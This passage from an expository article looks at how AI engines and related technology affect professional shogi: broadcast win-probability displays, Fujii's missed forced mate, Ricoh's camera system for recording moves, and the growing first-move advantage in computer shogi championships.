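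The magazine shows how much of the interest is in the players. It recommends restaurants that deliver to players during games, and one owner says she checks an app to see what they have ordered. Two postboxes near the station display a position from a prize-winning game that Habu played against Fujii in the town during the 2023 Osho match.

The association used the same appeal for its centenary. In August 2024, while Habu was president, the association and Koshien Stadium, which was also a hundred years old, announced an exhibition game between him and Fujii at the stadium on 8 December. The two would play in a VIP room while spectators in the stands followed the game on the main screen and professionals explained the moves from a stage. Afterwards the players would come out and review the game in front of the crowd.

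An audience drawn by personalities can also shrink quickly. The court judgment lists the view counts for the Yomiuri's free live video of three Ryuo matches, all of which Fujii won.

| Ryuo match | Games | Views | Views per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1,322,868 | about 220,000 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1,425,432 | about 356,000 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,006,396 | about 168,000 |

Views per game peaked in the autumn when Fujii won the last of the eight titles, then fell by more than half within a year. The court thought a YouTube channel that relayed the moves without permission had taken some of the viewers. The channel's owner argued that the shogi boom might have faded. Both may be right, and neither explanation has much to do with engines, which were already far stronger than humans in all three years.

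### The percentage on the screen

Viewers used to depend on a commentator to tell them who was ahead. Now broadcasts show an engine's estimate of each player's chance of winning after every move. According to Shiba and Noda, a professional shogi organisation uses Shiba's engine Kristallweizen in its streams, and the Asahi and Mainichi newspapers use it in their YouTube broadcasts. A beginner who cannot read the board can see a player's chances drop from 80% to 30% and know that the player has just made a serious mistake.

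On 5 August 2026, more than a year after Habu's presidency, Fujii, the best player in the world, played Akihito Hirose for the right to challenge for the Oza title. Tamaru describes how, near the end, the engine displayed a forced mate in 19 moves for Fujii. Hirose had used up his main thinking time and Fujii had four minutes left. Professionals watching the monitor in another room cried out when Fujii spent those four minutes and then played a different move. Hirose went on to win. The two players reviewed the game for about an hour without mentioning the mate, and Hirose learned of it only afterwards, from a reporter.

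Fujii missed the mate despite his record as a solver of checkmate problems. Tamaru explains that a composed problem always has a solution, whereas in a game a player must first suspect that a mate exists. Hirose's king seemed to have an escape route, and Fujii had few captured pieces to attack with. Tamaru did not think the position looked like a mate either.

The engine's figure doesn't account for the chance that a player will miss a move. A forced mate guarantees a win for a player who makes every move correctly. In a mate of 19 moves, the attacker makes ten of them. If a player had a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, but the screen would still show close to 100%.

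The main complaint about the percentages is that viewers see an evaluation without the reasons for it, and that a very difficult move can look like an easy one the player carelessly missed. In *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*, Takizawa (2024), who helped write the first shogi program in 1974, says most human players do not properly understand engines' moves. He wants programs to show the lines they considered and the score of each, so that people can enjoy watching them.

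Habu had addressed part of the problem before his presidency, in Business Insider Japan's *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game* (2020). He said an engine's figures are probabilities and should not be treated as absolute. He added that games had quite often gone badly for players who followed an engine's suggestions for more than a dozen moves, so players still had to decide for themselves. The same caution applies to viewers, though he was talking about players. He also said engines were becoming more human-like, whereas in 2017 he had found their play incoherent.

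The percentages probably do more good than harm. A beginner without them would not understand the position any better, and would have less reason to keep watching. They are most useful alongside a commentator who can say whether a person could find the engine's move. Mistakes are also part of the game's appeal. The article on Fujii's missed mate suggests that shogi is difficult and interesting because even he can overlook a mate.

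### Recording games by camera

The 2020 interview also covered a more routine use of AI, recording the moves of official games. The association relied mostly on its apprentices to write down every move of more than 3,000 games a year, but it was running short of them, partly because more were staying in education. Habu also attributed the shortage partly to livestreams, which let apprentices watch several games at once from home. Before that, they had learned by sitting beside professionals and recording their games. The shortage also threatened the association's income from game records.

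The electronics company Ricoh had been working on a solution since June 2018. A camera on the ceiling films the board, and a neural network identifies each piece and its square. There are only eight types of piece, or 14 kinds of face including the promoted sides, but the lettering varies from set to set and the wood grain can cause recognition errors. Ricoh's engineers trained the network on about 20,000 images of pieces from official games. The system also checks the network's output against the rules of shogi, and tries to work out the correct position if the network reports an illegal move or a hand covers a piece. It also times the moves and detects fouls and repeated positions.

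Habu tried the system during the interview, and its speed and accuracy impressed him. Ricoh posted the article on 28 July 2020, nearly three years before his presidency. The interview probably took place earlier, since the article describes a trial in a women's tournament in July 2019 and mentions full operation from April 2020 as a future step. It is unclear whether the association ever adopted the system fully. Habu appears to have made no public statement about it as president.

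### What if the first move decides the game?

Shogi players have always known that moving first is a slight advantage, but among engines it has become a large one. At the World Computer Shogi Championship of 3 to 5 May 2026, eleven months after Habu left office, the side moving first won 83.9% of the time in the final league, The Asahi Shimbun reported. Eight programs played each other once, for a total of 28 games, so the percentage corresponds to 23.5 points, with a draw counting as half a win.

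That is a small sample, and if the games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93%. But the increase is too large to put down to luck. According to Takizawa, in the final leagues of the five championships up to 2024, the first player won 73 games, the second player won 53, and 14 were drawn. Counting each draw as half a win, the first player scored 57%. If the true rate were still 57%, a result as lopsided as 2026's would occur less than 1% of the time.

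Human professionals are nowhere near this. Over the long run the player moving first has won about 52% or 53% of their games, although the figure varies from season to season. The likely reason for the difference is that people make more mistakes, and a simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the first move is worth a fixed lead d, and the two players' mistakes add up to a random swing with standard deviation s. If the swing follows a normal distribution, the first player's chance of winning is

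P = Φ(d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 52.5% requires d/s to be about 0.06, and a rate of 84% requires it to be about 1. If the lead is the same for both, the swing from mistakes must be about sixteen times larger in human games. The model is crude, and the lead itself is probably larger for engines, because their developers prepare long opening lines that make the most of it. Humans cannot remember nearly as many.

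The advantage of moving first is already a practical problem for computer tournaments. Over seven games, some programs must move first four times and others three. When the side moving first wins five games out of six, that difference can matter more than the programs' strength. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the two leading programs in May each scored only five points out of seven, and a tiebreak decided the title. Morooka (2026) wrote in *将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に* that by November the side moving first was winning 80% of games in a computer tournament even with a handicap, and that such events were becoming hard to run.

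People at the May championship worried that an engine might eventually find an unbeatable strategy for the first player. Morooka's headline calls this only a matter of time. Takizawa was less worried in 2024, when he wrote that shogi was still very far from being completely solved. A high winning rate for the first player does not prove that such a strategy exists, because a proof would have to cover every possible defence, and the second player may have some that engines have not yet found.

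People could still play shogi competitively even if a computer proved that the first player can always win. To use the proof, a player would need to know a reply to everything the opponent might try. With just three reasonable moves for the opponent at each of 50 turns, that would mean learning 3^50 lines, or about 700 billion trillion. Players would soon have to think for themselves, as they do now when their preparation runs out. Habu's advice to practise for the unknown, given in an April 2026 essay after he left office, would therefore still hold.

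A more realistic danger is that professionals memorise enough of the engines' lines to make moving first a noticeably bigger advantage. Title matches are partly protected because the players alternate who moves first, and they draw lots again if the match goes to a deciding game. A knockout game has no such balance. Go compensates the second player with extra points, but shogi has no points to add, so the association would have to change something else, such as the time each player gets.

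Habu appears to have said nothing about the first-move advantage or changes to the rules while he was president. He had little reason to raise the matter, because the championship figures published at the time showed that moving first gave engines only a moderate advantage. There is still no strong case for changing the professional rules, and there won't be one unless the first player's share of wins in human games rises well above its usual level.
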